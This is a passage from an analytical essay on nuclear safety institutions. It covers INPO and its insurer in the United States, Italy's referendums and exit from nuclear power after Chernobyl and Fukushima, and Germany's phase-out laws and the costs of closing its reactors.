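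INPO also analyses faults and accidents at all plants and warns other operators about any that could happen at theirs. No such warning reached Three Mile Island. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a GAO audit for Congress, describes a warning INPO gave operators in February 1990 about relief valves at several plants that could leak because parts were set wrongly.

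INPO comes closest to official power in training. It accredits each company's training programmes for reactor staff, and the NRC largely relies on that accreditation. A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority to INPO (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

### Why insurance helped only after the accident

A bad grade from INPO costs a company money, even though INPO can't fine anyone. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), also founded after Three Mile Island, insures reactor owners against damage to their own plants, the cost of decontamination and the loss of electricity production. NEIL is a mutual insurer, so its policyholders own it and ultimately pay for one another's accidents. It reviews INPO's grades at least once a year and charges sites with good grades less. No company has tried to leave INPO. One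 that did would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would probably lose its insurance.

American reactor owners already shared liability for one another's accidents before Three Mile Island. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited a reactor owner's liability to the public after an accident and required the owner to carry insurance, which a pool of ordinary insurers provided. In 1975 Congress added a requirement that every reactor owner in the country pay a share of any damage beyond that insurance. In principle this gave each company a reason to worry about safety at the others' reactors four years before the accident, yet no company proposed anything like INPO.

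Trout's explanation is that the companies would pay only after a disaster, so until then a badly run plant cost the others nothing. NEIL charges premiums in advance, so its members pay for risk every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. The size of the payments probably mattered too, because the 1975 scheme limited each company's contribution to $5 million per reactor, which was trivial compared with the reactor's value.

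I doubt that insurance explains why the companies founded INPO. They announced their plans within months of seeing a reactor wrecked, and INPO relied mainly on peer pressure before NEIL started using INPO's grades. Insurance better explains why no company has left since, even as memories of the accident faded.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's pressure on operators did not always work. From December 1984, inspectors reported serious problems throughout Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. INPO was unhappy with the company's response, so it scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent letters explaining its concerns in more detail. These efforts failed, and the NRC, alerted by INPO's concerns, eventually ordered the plant to shut down.

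Philadelphia Electric then submitted a plan for restarting the plant. INPO convened a panel from the rest of the industry, which condemned the plan as seriously flawed, and in 1988 several of the company's top executives lost their jobs. The oil spill commission describes close cooperation between INPO and the NRC, while Trout, relying on Rees, says INPO got the chief executive and the chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

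Other companies concluded that they could not safely ignore INPO. But removing the managers had taken more than three years, and private criticism had failed until the NRC stepped in. INPO knew what was wrong and could speak for the industry, and the NRC could cost the owner money every day by keeping the plant closed. INPO's harsh letters must have been more persuasive after Peach Bottom, because executives knew that the NRC might act next.

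### How much safer did the plants become?

American reactors have run far better since INPO's early years. One of Ellis's slides summarises the results, without labels, as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th". These figures appear to mean that a typical plant's output rose from 63 to 92 per cent of its maximum, automatic shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and workers' radiation doses fell to a sixth of their earlier level.

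Meltdowns are too rare to measure in the same way, but their absence is informative. Trout cites a 1981 study that used insurance premiums to infer that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The government's latest estimate at the time was once in 20,000, and a later study of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. American reactors have operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979. At the insurers' rate, there would have been at least ten more cases of serious core damage, but there have been none. Either the insurers were much too pessimistic or the plants became much safer. The improvement in everyday operation suggests that at least some of the gain in safety was real.

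It is much harder to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every company licensed to build or run an American reactor has belonged to INPO from the start, as the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* points out, so members can't be compared with non-members. The NRC made its own reforms at around the same time, and Benson found evidence that the political changes of the 1970s also made plants safer.

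Companies also had commercial reasons to improve. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Seven shutdowns a year would cost $70 million per reactor. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies with several reactors bought plants from companies with only one or two. A plant in a competitive market earns nothing while it is shut, and a large operator can spread good practice among its own plants without INPO's help. Consolidation has continued, and INPO now has 22 members, down from 26 in 2010.

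Timing helps a little to separate these causes. Camacho reports that a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology credited INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Most of the sales and market reforms came later, so they cannot explain those gains, though they may explain much of the increase in output over the following decade. By 2007 there was little room for improvement, and the typical plant's availability stayed between about 91 and 92 per cent until at least 2014.

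I think INPO probably deserves substantial credit for the fall in shutdowns during the 1980s and 1990s, because sharing the causes of past failures directly helps prevent repeats. I give it less credit for the later rise in output. Place himself says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the companies' own staff deserve most of the credit for the industry's improvement.

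### Secrecy and the regulator

People who live near reactors can't see the grades. In a letter about an agreement between INPO and the NRC, Tom Walsh of the campaign group Retire Nine Mile One complained that an industry watchdog was eliminating the public scrutiny guaranteed by law. INPO's defenders reply that staff speak more freely to inspectors when their words won't appear in a newspaper. This is plausible, and Blandford and May think INPO balances openness and privacy well. But nobody has tested whether the system would still work if INPO published the grades.

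The NRC publishes notices warning operators about possible faults, and at the time it issued about 90 a year. GAO found that in about twelve cases over two years, the NRC had not published a notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, so the public did not get the warning. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless, which would inform the public without exposing INPO's own reports.

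A related worry is that the regulator will do less because INPO exists. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a government watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back special inspections of plant management because INPO was doing similar work.

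Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reports that in the early 1990s INPO accused NRC staff of interfering in the management of plants, and that the agency's chairman ordered an independent review. INPO behaved like an advocate for the industry in that dispute, although Ellis insists that it is not one.

Peer pressure without a strong regulator has worked poorly elsewhere. In 2004, American financial regulators let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended it four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". INPO's supporters mostly accept that peer pressure is not enough, and present INPO as an addition to the NRC. Peach Bottom suggests that INPO would be much weaker alone.

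The NRC now plans to reduce inspections. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments are far more intrusive than the NRC's, and he has defended the plan by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture depends partly on fear of the NRC, cutting inspections could weaken it.

Some new companies also seem less convinced that they need INPO. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Several others said they might join later, and most had never built a reactor, so it is too early to conclude that they are rejecting INPO. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to gain membership, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Insurers may persuade others to follow, because they use INPO's standards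 when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

### Davis-Besse

INPO's worst known failure happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where a 1977 incident could have served as a warning to Three Mile Island. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had developed for years despite inspections meant to catch such neglect.

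In response, INPO worked with an industry group to write *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), which acknowledges that problems had "crept in" and that the plant could have prevented or limited the damage. It tells managers to distinguish what is prudent from what the rules allow, and not to rely on a narrow set of performance figures. A reactor with a corroding lid can have excellent output and no emergency shutdowns until the lid fails, so the figures that best show INPO's success would not have revealed this danger.

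INPO's defenders can fairly say that the lining held, nobody was hurt and the NRC's inspectors missed the corrosion too. But a second set of inspectors is much less useful if it overlooks the same things as the first. We would expect even a good system to miss something in more than twenty years, so Davis-Besse does not show that INPO is ineffective, but it does show that the absence of accidents was partly luck.

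### Attempts to copy INPO

After Chernobyl, reactor operators agreed to create a global version of INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It spreads information among plants, but Blandford and May judge that it has little real authority and offers no effective financial incentive to improve. INPO works with one national regulator and an insurer that its members own, whereas WANO deals with companies and state enterprises under many governments, some of which would not welcome foreign criticism.

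Information alone was not enough to prevent the Fukushima accident. In 1999 a flood at the Le Blayais plant in France had shown that water could threaten a reactor's safety equipment. Twelve years later, a tsunami flooded the emergency power equipment at Fukushima Daiichi, whose operator was a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

The offshore oil industry faced a crisis like Three Mile Island in April 2010, when a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The accident killed 11 people and caused the worst offshore oil spill in American history. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission that investigated it, soon proposed a body like INPO, as long as a government regulator strongly supported it, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

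The commission saw obvious similarities between the oil and nuclear industries. One company's spill had damaged the whole oil industry, and oil companies needed government permission to drill, just as electricity companies needed it to run reactors. Offshore safety also had plenty of room for improvement. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died on the job more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both.

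However, oil companies compete much more directly than the electricity companies of 1979, most of which served their own regions. Oil companies also use a wider range of equipment, work in constantly changing locations and have technical secrets they don't want a rival's engineers to see. They also worried that cooperating on safety could get them accused of breaking competition law. Ellis gives similar reasons for thinking that INPO is hard to copy, and adds that nuclear operators had essentially identical technology and little intellectual property to protect.

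The commission particularly wanted the new body to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote the industry's technical standards and was also its main lobbyist. One industry representative had told the commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator" that nearly every company could already meet. NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), a blog run by the nuclear lobby, reported that in January 2011 the commission's other co-chair, Bob Graham, still called it an open question whether the industry would act. Later that year the oil companies set up a Center for Offshore Safety, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute.

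## Why did Italy abandon nuclear power after Chernobyl?

Italy closed all of its reactors within about four years of Chernobyl and abandoned two large ones it was still building, whereas American companies kept running their reactors after Three Mile Island. In a November 1987 referendum, Italians voted heavily against three legal provisions that helped the industry. The usual explanation for the closures is that this was a vote to end nuclear power, but nobody asked voters whether to close a reactor.

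### A small programme that kept failing to grow

When the Chernobyl accident happened, Italy had three working reactors and a fourth that had shut permanently. The capacities and early dates below come from Certifico's *I referendum abrogativi del nucleare del 1987* (2022).

| Plant | Capacity (megawatts) | Grid connection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latina | 200 | 1963 | Closed December 1987 |
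| Garigliano | 150 | 1964 | Stopped 1978, retired 1982 |
| Trino 1 | 260 | 1964 | Closed July 1990 |
| Caorso | 860 | 1978 | Closed July 1990 |
| Montalto di Castro | 2 × 982 | Never | Begun 1982, abandoned August 1988 |
| Trino 2 | 2 × 950 | Never | Work suspended December 1987 |

The three working reactors would have produced about 11.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year at full power. Italy needed about 240 TWh in 1990, according to Altronovecento's *Intervento al Senato nella discussione di mozioni sul piano energetico nazionale* (1990), a Senate speech. Nuclear power therefore probably supplied no more than about 5 per cent of Italy's electricity.

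In 1966 the state electricity company, Enel, aimed to have 12,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*, an industry profile. By 1980 it had connected only one more reactor, Caorso. Enel's biggest problem was finding places to build. In 1973 and 1974 it ordered two reactors for Lazio, the region around Rome, and two for Molise in the south. Opposition in Molise forced it to move that pair to Lombardy and Piedmont, where the regional governments also resisted. Construction began only on the Lazio pair, at Montalto di Castro, eight years after the orders.

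Parliament repeatedly changed the rules to speed up the choice of sites. A 1975 law set deadlines for regions and towns to agree on sites. In January 1983 another law let a committee of ministers choose the site if local governments missed the deadline, and made Enel pay towns and regions that hosted nuclear or coal plants.

Besides the difficulty with sites, a nuclear plant cost about twice as much as a fossil-fuel plant of the same size, according to *L'ultimo respiro del nucleare italiano* (Labbate, 2025), a history based on government and party archives. Enel went on building oil-fired power stations while it waited. Forecasters also overestimated demand, as they had in the United States. The 1981 energy plan's forecast of 310 TWh for 1990 was nearly 30 per cent too high. Even so, the government adopted a plan for more reactors in March 1986, a month before Chernobyl.

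### Why the ballot did not ask about closing reactors

Italian voters can use a referendum to repeal all or part of a law, but not to write a new one. Campaigners need 500,000 signatures, and the Constitutional Court has to accept the question. The result counts only if more than half of the electorate votes.

Opponents of nuclear power had already asked in 1980 for a referendum to repeal the main parts of the 1975 siting law. Italy's Constitutional Court refused in *Sentenza 31/1981* (1981), because voters cannot repeal laws that are closely tied to a treaty. The court held that repeal would have blocked any nuclear programme and so broken Italy's commitments under the 1957 treaty that set up Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community.

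Within two weeks of the Chernobyl explosion, campaigners registered three narrower referendum questions, and by 6 August 1986 they had handed in more than 950,000 signatures. The questions concerned how Italian authorities shared powers and money, and what Enel could do abroad. The treaty covered none of these matters, so the Corte costituzionale accepted all three questions in *Sentenza 25/1987* (1987).

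The vote took place on 8 and 9 November 1987. These are the official results, from the Ministero dell'Interno's *Referendum popolari*:

| Provision to repeal | For repeal | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers' power to choose nuclear sites when local authorities fail to | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| Enel's payments to towns and regions that host nuclear or coal plants | 79.7% | 20.3% |
| Enel's right to join in building and running nuclear plants abroad | 71.9% | 28.1% |

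Repealing the first provision mattered most because ministers could no longer overrule local authorities by choosing a site themselves. Local authorities had delayed nearly every project since the early 1970s, so new plants became very unlikely. The repeal did not affect reactors that already had a site, including those at Montalto.

The majorities are also a little less impressive when set against the turnout, the blank or spoiled papers and the results of the other questions. Turnout was 65.1 per cent, the lowest in the forty years of the Republic, as the Communist daily l'Unità (1987) noted. About one voter in eight left the nuclear questions blank or spoiled the paper, so 46 per cent of the electorate voted to repeal the siting power. On the same days, 80 and 85 per cent voted yes to two unrelated questions about the justice system. Some people were probably voting yes to everything,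 though the smaller yes vote on Enel's foreign projects suggests that others considered each question separately.

### How three clauses became an exit

Environmental groups, the Greens, the Communist youth organisation and small left-wing parties started the campaign, according to a short history on the Environment & Society Portal. They needed allies to close the industry, and their campaign became much more powerful when the Communists, the main opposition party, and the Socialists, who belonged to the governing coalition, backed it. The Christian Democrats, the largest party in government, feared losing votes and left the question to their supporters' consciences. Labbate names only the small Republican and Liberal parties as exceptions to the general turn against nuclear power.

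The Environment & Society Portal describes the Socialists as traditionally in favour of nuclear power and suggests that they changed sides to win votes. Labbate's evidence suggests their doubts were older. The Socialists abstained on the nuclear part of the energy plan in 1977, and several prominent members proposed a three-year moratorium in early 1979. But their leader, Bettino Craxi, was prime minister in 1985 when the government promised to speed up the energy plan. Chernobyl seems to have settled an existing argument within the party. Even then, the party asked only for a pause of a few years and insisted that the referendums were about safety, not about whether to have nuclear power.

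The vote came later than campaigners had hoped. In June 1986 parliament froze the new energy plan until a national conference could discuss it. Environmentalists boycotted the conference, which met in February 1987, and the experts there favoured keeping nuclear power. The coalition then collapsed, and Italy held an early election in June. According to a bill published by the Parlamento italiano, the referendum law did not allow a vote so soon after an election, so parliament had to amend it before the autumn.

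The day after the polls closed, Green deputies proposed stopping all nuclear work and closing every plant. The industry minister, the Republican Adolfo Battaglia, wanted to keep a small nuclear programme. He set out this policy on 16 December in a debate recorded in the Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto stenografico* (1987). The government would close Latina, suspend Trino 2 and plan no more plants of the existing kind, but it would keep Caorso and Trino 1 if they met safety conditions. It would decide about Montalto later.

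Battaglia cared more about keeping Italy's nuclear expertise than about the electricity. He warned that if Italy left nuclear power, it would struggle to return because it would no longer know how to build the safer reactors of the future. He has been right so far, although the cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 to bring nuclear power back.

The government made the policy a matter of confidence and won the vote on 18 December. Labbate found that the approved resolution endorsed a limited nuclear programme, and l'Unità (1987) reported the next morning that the government was keeping Trino 1 and Caorso. *Verifica di congruità dei criteri adottati per determinare i rimborsi degli oneri* (1998), by Italy's energy regulator, the Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas, says that the resolution committed the government to closing its existing plants, but this is probably a mistake.

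The compromise broke down over Montalto, where two planned reactors would have had about one and a half times the capacity of the three working ones. The government had suspended work on the nuclear part of the site and promised a decision by 31 January 1988, but let the date pass to avoid a fight with the Socialists. It reopened the site on 10 March, which infuriated the Socialists, and Prime Minister Giovanni Goria resigned the next day.

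His successor, Ciriaco De Mita, governed with the same five parties and kept Battaglia as minister, but his government agreed to give up nuclear power. Battaglia's committee of experts reported in June that Italy needed nuclear power to meet European energy targets. In August the government stopped Montalto for good by emergency decree, and later had it converted into a conventional power station.

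Caorso and Trino 1 officially stayed open for another two years, but neither was running by June 1990, when the lower house debated closing them. According to the Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto stenografico* (1990), Battaglia accepted the closures but pointed out that deputies were also asking for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions, which he thought almost impossible without nuclear power. On 26 July, ministers ordered both plants to close, although Italy had officially adopted only a five-year moratorium on new reactors of the traditional kind.

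Between 1990 and 1994 the authorities approved 10,738 billion lire (about €5.5 billion) in compensation for these decisions, with more than four fifths going to Enel and the rest to its contractors. The money came from a surcharge that customers were already paying on their electricity. In December 1988 ministers had reasoned that, at current energy prices, keeping the surcharge would cover the cost without noticeably raising bills. A sharp rise in bills would have made it harder to win public support for leaving nuclear power.

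### How much did Chernobyl change?

Italy had been ordering and building few reactors for years before the accident. After starting construction of Caorso in 1970, Enel had made substantial progress on only one other plant, Montalto. Most of the reactors in the March 1986 plan would probably have met the same local resistance as those in earlier plans, so Chernobyl was at most a small part of the reason they were never built.

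But without the accident, Enel would very likely have finished Montalto and kept running Caorso. Montalto already had its site, and the World Nuclear Association describes it as almost complete when the government stopped it. Caorso had been connected to the grid for only twelve years when it closed. Their combined capacity would have been about 2,800 megawatts, more than twice what Italy had in operation in 1986. Latina and Trino 1 were small and more than twenty years old, so closing them early mattered much less.

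Before Chernobyl, Italy's official policy was to expand nuclear power, but there was already opposition. Campaigners had gathered enough signatures for a referendum in 1980, and one governing party had doubted nuclear power for a decade. The accident won these opponents the support of a large majority.

Labbate concludes that the exit was a political choice, since the three referendum questions did not require it and Italy could at least have kept its research and foreign partnerships. The questions did not legally require an exit, although voters had explicitly rejected Enel's nuclear ventures abroad. In practice, the government had little room. Battaglia tried to use the difference between the ballot's wording and what many voters meant by their vote, but his compromise lasted three months because the Socialists could bring down any coalition that went ahead with the Montalto plant. Most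 other European governments kept their reactors after Chernobyl.

### The second vote, in 2011

Silvio Berlusconi's government announced in May 2008 that Italy would start building reactors again within five years. One of his ministers called the earlier closures a €50 billion mistake. A 2009 law set a target for nuclear power to supply a quarter of Italy's electricity by 2030, and Enel and the French company EDF began studying at least four large reactors, with the first due to open in 2020.

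The campaign for a referendum on this plan began before Fukushima, so the accident did not cause it. Antonio Di Pietro's opposition party, Italy of Values, launched the petition in 2010, and the Corte costituzionale accepted the question in *Sentenza 28/2011* (2011) on 12 January 2011, two months before the tsunami. This time the question covered the laws that allowed new reactors, so Italians were voting directly on whether to build them.

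After the accident the government declared a moratorium and then repealed its own nuclear rules by decree, which might have left nothing to decide in the planned referendum on them. Opposition deputies said the government also wanted to keep turnout low, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Decreto omnibus il governo pone la fiducia*. The same ballot included a question on a law that helped Berlusconi avoid appearing in court, and without the nuclear question too few people might vote for the result to count. A government deputy replied that the decree could not be a dodge, because it repealed every nuclear rule. On 1 June Italy's highest appeal court ruled that the nuclear vote should go ahead, with the question rewritten to cover the decree.

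Turnout was the main uncertainty, because no referendum to repeal a law had reached the 50 per cent threshold since 1995. Berlusconi urged people not to vote. On 12 and 13 June, 54.8 per cent of the electorate voted, and 94 per cent of them chose repeal. Before the polls closed, Berlusconi said that Italy would have to "say goodbye to nuclear power", as World Nuclear News' *Italy says no* reported.

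Berlusconi's coalition had just lost badly in local elections, and some analysts saw the referendum as another verdict on him. Di Pietro said that people should not read too much politics into it. But according to the anti-nuclear group WISE, he also used his victory press conference to call again for Berlusconi's resignation.

The results don't show what brought people to the polls. The other three questions, two of them about water, drew the same turnout to within about 22,000 votes and passed with majorities of 95 to 96 per cent, so most people evidently voted yes on all four. The 94 per cent vote for repeal also overstates the consensus, because supporters of nuclear power could help their side more by staying at home. But the 25.6 million people who voted for repeal made up 51 per cent of the whole electorate, so they would have won even if everyone else had voted no.

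Fukushima may well have raised turnout enough to make the vote valid. Berlusconi's government had already repealed the nuclear laws by decree, but if one in eleven voters had stayed at home, turnout would have fallen below the threshold and he would have been free to try again later. The programme that the accident stopped was much less advanced than Montalto had been in 1986. Enel had not started construction, and three regions had tried to ban reactors from their territory. Enel also owned a share of the reactor that EDF was building at Flamanville in France, which was the type Enel wanted for Italy. It gave up that share in December 2012, after the estimated cost had risen to €8.5 billion.

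## Why did Germany close its reactors after Fukushima?

Fukushima led Germany to close working reactors, whereas in Italy it stopped a nuclear programme that consisted mostly of plans. Eight of Germany's 17 reactors never ran again after the spring of 2011, and the last three shut in April 2023. But German politicians had voted in 2002 to close all the country's reactors, and had postponed the closures only three months before the accident. How much Fukushima changed depends largely on whether the 2002 decision or the postponement would have lasted without the accident.

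### Opposition since the 1970s

West Germany began building commercial reactors in 1967, with support from both left and right. The first opponents lived near the proposed sites and often had local worries. At Wyhl, in the south-west, winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would change the local climate. *Europe After Fukushima* (Kersten, Uekoetter and Vogt, 2012) describes how these opponents taught themselves about reactor hazards and licensing, and came to worry mainly about accidents. Campaigners stopped the Wyhl plant and a reprocessing plant at Gorleben, but reactors at Brokdorf and Grohnde opened despite heavy protest.

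The movement lasted because it found political allies. Opposition to nuclear power defined the Green Party from its founding in 1980. The Social Democrats, one of the two largest parties, had once been enthusiastic about reactors, but they voted to abandon them after Chernobyl, whose fallout reached much of Germany. The Christian Democrats and the smaller Free Democrats continued to support nuclear power. They governed together from 1982 to 1998, so Chernobyl did not change government policy the way it did in Italy.

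Meanwhile the industry was losing interest in new reactors. By the 1980s, German electricity companies had realised that they had forecast far too much demand, as American companies had a few years earlier. Protesters who delayed reactors had in effect saved the companies a great deal of money. The last new reactor opened in 1989, and nobody has seriously proposed another since reunification in 1990. Germany therefore had no reactor construction for Fukushima to stop, and the only open question was how long the existing plants would run.

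### The laws of 2002 and 2010

The Social Democrats and Greens won power in 1998 and agreed a phase-out with the electricity companies in 2000. It became law in April 2002, banning new reactors and giving each existing one a fixed amount of electricity it could produce before closing. According to *After Fukushima*, a history by the federal nuclear waste office (BASE), these allowances corresponded to an average life of 32 years. Because the law limited electricity produced, a reactor that stood idle for a year could close a year later. Owners could also move allowances from one reactor to another. The Stade plant closed in 2003 and the Obrigheim plant in 2005.

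Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, elected in 2009, wanted Germany's 17 reactors to run longer. A December 2010 law gave the older ones eight more years and the newer ones fourteen, an average of twelve. In return, the owners had to pay a tax on nuclear fuel of about €2.3 billion a year, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Germany Throws 14-Year Lifeline to Nuclear Power Plants* (2010).

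Even this law kept the ban on new reactors, and the government called nuclear power a "bridging technology" that Germany needed only until renewable energy could take over. The extension still set off large protests, and the Social Democrats and Greens opposed it.

### The spring of 2011

On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, Merkel's government announced a three-month moratorium and a safety review of every plant. The owners had to shut the seven oldest reactors, and an eighth, Krümmel, which was already off the grid, stayed off. Over the following weeks about 250,000 people demonstrated against nuclear power.

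Baden-Württemberg, a wealthy industrial state with four of Germany's 17 reactors, held an election on 27 March. Nearly half of voters considered energy the most important issue, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Looking back* (2016). The Christian Democrats lost the state, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state government.

Merkel may have changed course because she feared losing the election. The defeat itself cannot have been the cause, because the moratorium came 13 days before the vote. Follert, Gleißner and Möst (2021) argue in *What Can Politics Learn from Management Decisions?* that governments follow voters' perception of a risk even when the risk itself has not changed, though they admit that this is hard to test. Martin Faulstich, who chaired the government's environmental advisory council, instead told Clean Energy Wire that Merkel, a physicist,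 had believed a meltdown could never happen in an advanced country like Germany or Japan, and changed her mind after Fukushima.

Both explanations may be true. The election probably mattered more for later policy, because a party that had shut down reactors and still lost to the Greens had little to gain from restarting them. Kersten and colleagues see the exit as the easiest course for Merkel, since the reactors were going to close eventually.

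### Two commissions, two questions

The Reactor Safety Commission, an expert panel that advises the environment ministry, carried out the safety review, which examined how well each plant would cope with events worse than its designers had planned for. Its first findings, on 16 May, were fairly reassuring. German plants appeared better prepared than Fukushima for floods and power cuts, according to the Federal Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*. The panel also found no consistent pattern by age or design, so the government had little technical reason to single out the oldest reactors.

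Two weeks later, a second commission, the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, recommended closing every reactor within ten years. Merkel had appointed its 17 members in early April, including a cardinal, a bishop and Ulrich Beck, a sociologist who studied how modern societies deal with risk. In its report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), the commission did not dispute the engineers' findings. It accepted that Fukushima had changed how people saw the risks of nuclear power but not the risks themselves.

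The two commissions reached different kinds of conclusion because they were answering different questions. The engineers asked whether a plant could withstand a particular flood, earthquake or power cut, while the Ethics Commission asked whether Germans should accept the remaining danger when they had other ways to produce electricity. Good results on the engineers' tests could not settle the second question, because every such test relies on assumptions about, for example, how high the water might rise, and the tsunami at Fukushima had exceeded the assumed height. The accident had also happened in a technologically advanced country, where for weeks nobody could say when the emergency would end or how far the contamination would spread.

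The usual way to compare risks is to multiply the damage an accident would do by its probability. If an accident that would cost €500 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, its expected cost is €5 million a year. By this measure, the risk is no worse than minor mishaps that cost €5 million every year.

Some members of the Ethics Commission refused to judge nuclear power by multiplying the probability of an accident by its damage. They argued that the damage from the worst accidents has no known limit in space or time, so there is no figure to multiply. They also thought it unacceptable to let nuclear disasters happen in order to learn from them, the way road safety improves through lessons from crashes. And they held that nobody has the right to expose other people to such a disaster, however unlikely.

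Other members thought that every source of energy carries risks and that nuclear power can be compared with the rest, though the result might differ between countries and over time. For Germany in 2011, they thought the comparison favoured closing the reactors, because in almost all studies renewable energy and greater efficiency posed lower risks to health and the environment.

The two groups did not settle their dispute, but they agreed that it can be reasonable to count one huge disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same expected harm. They also agreed that each reactor should close as soon as something less risky could replace it. A supporter of nuclear power could accept this conclusion, so the report was very useful to a government that had just extended the reactors' lives.

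If nobody may impose a risk of unlimited damage on others, it is hard to see why Germans should have accepted that risk for another ten years. Kersten and colleagues also point out this inconsistency. The argument from safer alternatives is compatible with a gradual exit, but it depends on what replaces the reactors. The commission warned that Germany could not simply burn more fossil fuel or import nuclear electricity from its neighbours. But less than three months into the moratorium, it was already confident that a less risky supply could replace the eight idle reactors.

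On 30 June parliament approved the exit by 513 votes out of 600. Most votes against it came from the Left Party, which wanted to close the reactors sooner. The law took effect on 6 August. It cancelled the 2010 extension, restored the 2002 allowances and ended the operating licences of the eight idle reactors. Unlike the 2002 law, it also gave each of the other nine a final closing date, the last of them at the end of 2022.

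### One reactor under three laws

Isar 2, a large reactor in Bavaria, joined the grid in January 1988. The Franco-German journal Dokumente/Documents (2010) listed 2020 as its expected closing year under the 2002 law. The extension gave it 14 more years because it was one of the newer reactors.

| | Closing date of Isar 2 | Age at closing |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 law | About 2020 | 32 |
| 2010 law | About 2034 | 46 |
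| 2011 law | End of 2022 at the latest | Almost 35 |
| What happened | 15 April 2023 | 35 |

Fukushima shortened Isar 2's operation by about eleven years compared with the 2010 law, but the reactor still ran about three years longer than expected under the 2002 law. One likely reason for the extra time is that owners could transfer unused allowances from closed reactors to those still running.

The accident made more difference to the older reactors. The eight that closed at once would have run a while longer even under the 2002 law, because they had not used up their allowances. The seven oldest had all started up by 1980, so a 32-year life would have ended by about 2012, or some years later for those that had often stood idle.

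Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, upheld most of the 2011 law, according to its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016). But it ruled that the fixed closing dates unreasonably restricted two companies' property, because they could not use substantial parts of their 2002 allowances in their own reactors.

Kersten and colleagues are confident that without Fukushima, Merkel would not have reversed the extension on her own, but they call the accident an "accelerator" of a long decline. The extension would probably have survived at least until the 2013 federal election. After that, its future would have depended on the next coalition, because the Social Democrats and Greens had both opposed it. Isar 2 would probably have closed sometime between 2020 and 2034.

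Fukushima also changed the politics of the exit, which a comparison of dates doesn't show. The laws of 2002 and 2010 each had powerful opponents who could hope to repeal them after the next election. After Fukushima, the main pro-nuclear parties voted for the exit, and Clean Energy Wire reported in 2016 that it was still uncontested. A closing date is much harder to postpone when every large party supports it.

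The remaining closures went largely to plan. One reactor shut in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019, and three more shut at the end of 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany faced a gas shortage. The government brought extra coal plants into service but let the last three reactors (Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2) run for only three and a half months past their deadline. They shut on 15 April 2023. Some politicians have since called for reopening reactors.

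### What the closures cost

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power station's output from conditions such as demand, coal and gas prices, and the supply of renewable electricity (Deschenes, 2022, *Out of phase*). They then ran the model once with the closures and once as if the reactors had stayed open. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of what the closures changed. They could not simply compare electricity production before and after 2011, because demand, fuel prices and the amount of wind and solar power were also changing.

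Researchers found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity. The closures cost Germany €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from burning more fossil fuel caused more early deaths.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), an earlier working paper with the same title and data up to 2017, gives more detail. On average, Germany produced 53 TWh less nuclear electricity a year than it would have without the closures. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, net imports 10 TWh and gas 8 TWh, and lignite, or brown coal, replaced most of the rest. The closures raised carbon dioxide emissions from power stations by 13 per cent and wholesale electricity prices by about 4 per cent.

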